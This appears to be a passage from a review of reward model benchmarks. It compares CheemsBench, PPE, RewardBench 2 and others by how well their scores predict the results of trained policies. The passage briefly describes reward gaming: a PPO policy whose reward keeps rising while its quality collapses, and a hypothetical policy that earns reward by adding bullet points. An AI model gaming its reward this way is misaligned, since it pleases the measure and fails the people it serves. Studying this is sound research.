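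An algorithm resolves these contradictions by drawing an arrow from the better response to the worse one in every judgement and looking for loops. It merges the responses in each loop into a single tied group, repeats this until no loops remain, and then orders the groups. About 20% of the human judgements on public prompts and 22% on user prompts conflicted with the final rankings. Five responses per prompt give ten possible pairs, or 24,920 across the benchmark. The benchmark keeps 17,600 of these, about seven per prompt, and the rest were presumably dropped as ties.

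The labelling took around 5,000 hours, not counting the quality checks. An annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, which works out at an hour per prompt, and two annotators labelled each prompt independently.

CheemsBench scores reward models by accuracy over all the ordered pairs and by exact match, the share of prompts for which a model gets every pair right. Exact match is close to Kim's strict scoring. Wen and colleagues left out xi, the metric that had done best in their own synthetic experiments. Ties may be one reason, because accuracy can skip a tied pair, while xi in its simple form needs a complete ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best published reward model on CheemsBench, ordered 75% of its pairs correctly and got every pair right for about a third of the prompts. The same model scored 94% on RewardBench.

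To check whether these scores predict anything, Wen and colleagues ran best-of-32 with 26 open reward models on three tasks. The most informative task used human judges. Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote one baseline response and 32 candidates for each of 87 Chinese instructions that are not in the benchmark, and annotators marked whether each candidate beat the baseline. These 2,784 judgements were enough to evaluate all 26 reward models because every model chose from the same labelled candidates. GPT-4o judged the other two tasks, MT-Bench and a Chinese version of it.

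CheemsBench correlated more strongly with the results than RewardBench did on all three tasks. Wen and colleagues show the Spearman correlations only in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The human task has only 87 instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. This makes the ranking of the 26 reward models less reliable and probably lowers the correlation for every benchmark.

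CheemsBench differs from RewardBench in language, prompts, labels and number of responses, so its advantage can't be attributed to the five responses. Language alone can't explain the advantage either, because CheemsBench also predicted the English MT-Bench results better, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the other differences.

In a cleaner comparison, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same prompts and responses, and the relabelled versions predicted the outcomes less well. This held even for the two MT-Bench tasks, where GPT-4o was also the judge and its labels might have had an advantage. GPT-4o was less consistent than the annotators, with conflict rates of 26% on public prompts and 32% on user prompts, and it tended to favour whichever response came later. A benchmark designer who has a language model rank five responses to save money may therefore lose some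 of the benefit the extra responses were meant to add.

### Matching prompts to the use

The synthetic experiments suggested that accuracy on mathematics prompts best predicts mathematics results under best-of-n. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for a different use in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about the common knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures, written in each culture's own language. A reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate response from four.

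Zhang and colleagues used 20 reward models for best-of-16 selection on three tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour. CARB scores correlated strongly with the results, but scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, correlated only weakly. When they also trained a policy against each of 17 reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, r² with the results was above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench.

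Translating general prompts was evidently not enough to show which reward models handle cultural questions well. However, some of CARB's advantage may come from its format, since it tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses, while M-RewardBench uses pairs.

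## Tests with language models trained on the reward signal

Most of the tests described so far used best-of-n selection, and the policies that Kim and colleagues trained with PPO performed too similarly to rank the reward models reliably. Training is a harder test because the policy can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Several groups have trained policies against a range of reward models and compared the results with those models' benchmark scores.

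### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In October 2024, the same month as Wen's paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first reward model benchmark that its makers had checked against human votes on trained policies. One part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The other part contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program marks each response as correct or incorrect.

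Frick and colleagues took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy using a fixed set of better and worse responses. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response served as the better one in each training pair, and a response drawn at random from the ranking served as the worse one. The nine trained policies therefore differed only in which reward model was used to choose their training pairs. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

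The nine policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about ten points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before DPO, and four of the nine reward models did not improve its score. One of these was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had scored 94% on RewardBench and ranked first among the published reward models on CheemsBench.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. All nine reward models came from near the top of RewardBench's ranking, so the benchmark may still separate good reward models from poor ones, but developers choose among the models near the top. With only nine policies, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and prompt categories, so the best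 result is probably partly due to luck.

Two other PPE metrics, the Spearman and Kendall correlations, had almost no relationship with the Arena scores. The pairs contain responses from 20 language models, and these metrics compare the reward model's ranking of those models with the ranking from human votes. Wen's metrics, including xi, instead compare rankings of the responses to a single prompt, so this result is not good evidence against Wen's advice to rank several responses.

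A reward model can often misjudge single pairs and still rank language models well, because each of the 20 language models appears in about 1,600 pairs and the mistakes average out. On PPE's hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of the votes, the lowest of the nine reward models, yet it ranked the 20 language models most accurately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest on the benchmark's web page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, that accuracy may be the better measure for training and Spearman correlation for ranking language models.

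PPE's correctness part comes closer to testing Wen's advice. One of its metrics, the area under the ROC curve, is roughly the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one. With 32 responses per prompt, this resembles all-pairs accuracy. Frick and colleagues found that it correlated with the Arena scores more strongly than their other correctness metrics did. However, a calculation that is not in the paper, using the published averages, gives a correlation of a little over 0.6 both for this metric and for accuracy on five pairs per prompt. Nine policies are too few to tell whether the extra pairs helped.

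### Prompts close to the intended use

The human votes predicted the outcome better than any of the correctness metrics, even though they cover only two responses per prompt. The most likely reason is that the test closely matched the use. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same collection of Arena votes as the benchmark, and the policies were judged by the same kind of people who had cast those votes. This fits Wen's advice on prompts, although we can't tell how much of the effect came from the prompts and how much from the judges.

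Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. Wen and colleagues explained their PPO results similarly, after different types of prompt seemed to affect one another. The difference in correlation is too small to confirm this explanation.

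In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (April 2026) tested prompt matching for answers tailored to individual users. Each of their 2,830 questions has two answers of fairly similar general quality, one that meets a particular user's stated needs and one that deliberately ignores them. They used PPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against six reward models, and a larger language model judged how well the results met each user's needs. Scores on their benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older sets of personalised preferences. For best-of-16, the correlation was 0.26.

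Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. With that few, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.37 would occur by chance alone about half the time. Oddly, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark, at 49% to 59% depending on the topic, but it produced the second-best policy under both methods.

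### Four responses per prompt and 17 PPO runs

*RewardBench 2*, released in June 2025 and since revised, changed both the prompts and the number of responses. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. In five of its six categories, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model must score the correct one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

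RewardBench 2 first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 selection, using responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. The correlation is this high partly because the reward models range so widely, but the test is the largest best-of-n test of any of these benchmarks. Scores in the mathematics category predicted results in both mathematics and coding especially well, and the mathematics finding matches Wen's best-of-n experiment.

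The authors then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of their own reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3 models, trained on data that included the Tulu preferences | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu 3, made deliberately poor with flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
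| Two built on Tulu 3, trained only on preferences from another source | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three poor reward models. Among the nine in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score corresponded to hardly any difference in PPO results. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while reward models with much lower scores improved it by about six.

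Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is about 0.72, but it falls to about −0.72 without the three poor ones. For the remaining 14, the correlation is about −0.81 with the original RewardBench and about −0.29 with PPE's human votes. (These correlations were calculated from the published scores and are not in the paper.) The three benchmarks use different prompts and responses, and RewardBench 2 also uses a different number of responses per prompt, but none identifies which of the 14 work best with PPO. A benchmark gives each reward model one score regardless of the policy, so better test prompts or another metric can't fix a poor match between reward model and policy.

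*RewardBench 2* attributes the poor match mainly to lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT started from the same base model, but different organizations trained them further. The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the policy's responses before training, so the trouble must arise during PPO. The paper doesn't establish how. It also tested only one policy and three Llama-based reward models, and it did not train a Llama policy against the Tulu-based reward models to see whether the pattern reverses. A different lineage doesn't always prevent improvement, since InternLM2-7B-Reward raised Llama's Arena score by 26 points in Frick's DPO test.

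Wen's main experiment could not have revealed this effect, because all ten reward models and the policy started from the same Llama model. RewardBench 2 recommends that developers who use PPO copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the policy's lineage.

### Why the spacing of scores matters

Accuracy, Kendall's tau and xi depend only on the order in which a reward model ranks the responses. Best-of-n and the DPO procedure that Frick and colleagues used also depend only on this order. PPO and other policy gradient methods use the scores themselves. They make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's usual score, and a larger gap produces a larger change. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the policy learns little from them, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

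*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It proves a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

minimum training time is proportional to (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

With one eighth of the variance, the minimum time doubles.

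For example, suppose there are five possible responses to a prompt and the policy never writes the worst one. From worst to best, reward model A scores them −1, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, while reward model B scores them −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rankings are perfect, so A and B get the same all-pairs accuracy and the same xi. But A uses almost its whole range on a response that never occurs. Among the other four responses, if they are equally likely, B's variance is 2,500 times A's. If every prompt were like this, the minimum training time would be about 14 times longer with A. (The example is not in the paper.)

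The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable probability. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

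The main experiment used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the golden reward and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. Five proxy reward models were trained on different shares of the policy's own responses. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in golden reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

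The negative figure for accuracy needs careful interpretation. The five ordinary proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the evidence that variance matters separately comes from the sixth, which Wen and coauthors built to be accurate and slow. Its disadvantage is in speed. With longer training, the golden reward levels off sooner under the less accurate proxies and may fall.

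The same five proxies cast doubt on Wen's conclusion that test responses need not come from the policy's model. The proxy trained entirely on other models' responses was the most accurate of the five on such responses, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that proxies with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training the policy. Wen's ten reward models were all trained on the same responses, with only the labels changed, so they were less likely to differ in this way. Published reward models are trained on many different collections of responses, so they are probably more like the five proxies.

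Wen's design also makes it hard to separate accuracy from spacing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on clean preferences with 5% of the labels flipped should predict at most a 95% chance for the better response, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. With 15% flipped, the largest gap is 1.7. The noisier reward models in Wen's experiment were therefore probably less accurate and had more tightly packed scores, so accuracy may have got some of the credit for spacing. (This inference is not in either paper.)

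Variance alone is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will train a policy. When the researchers trained several policies against four published reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in golden reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy. A public benchmark therefore can't provide one variance figure that holds for every policy, but developers can measure variance without labels by scoring a sample of their own policy's responses. They first have to put the reward models on a common scale, because doubling all scores quadruples the variance.

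One category of RewardBench 2 tests the spacing between scores, using questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does better in this category if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are generative, meaning that they write a comparison of two responses before naming the better one, so researchers can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, they were 74.7% and 74.1%.

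Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with PPO, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The policy earned a reward of +1 when the reward model preferred its response to a reference response, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general tasks, while the quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

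The models differed far more in their reasons than in their choices. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its explanation missed the decisive point 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can earn rewards by adding bullet points.

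The paper proposes a fidelity score, the share of items on which the reward model gets both the choice and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.947 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. Lai and colleagues don't state how many reward models these figures cover, but their tables suggest seven: RRM-32B, two unmodified Qwen3 models and four that they trained themselves.

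RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the correlations are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, calculated here from the published scores because the paper does not report them. Two of the remaining six models had also been trained to give the right reasons, so the six are not a neutral sample. The fidelity score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, though it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 53 items.

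Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between choices and reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which compared language models' reasons with those of human annotators. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the annotators' reasons. Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to get both the choice and the reasons right. Policies trained with it did better on Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, with a 7% gain in creative writing. Neither study's measure works for the scalar reward models that Wen tested, because those models give no reasons.
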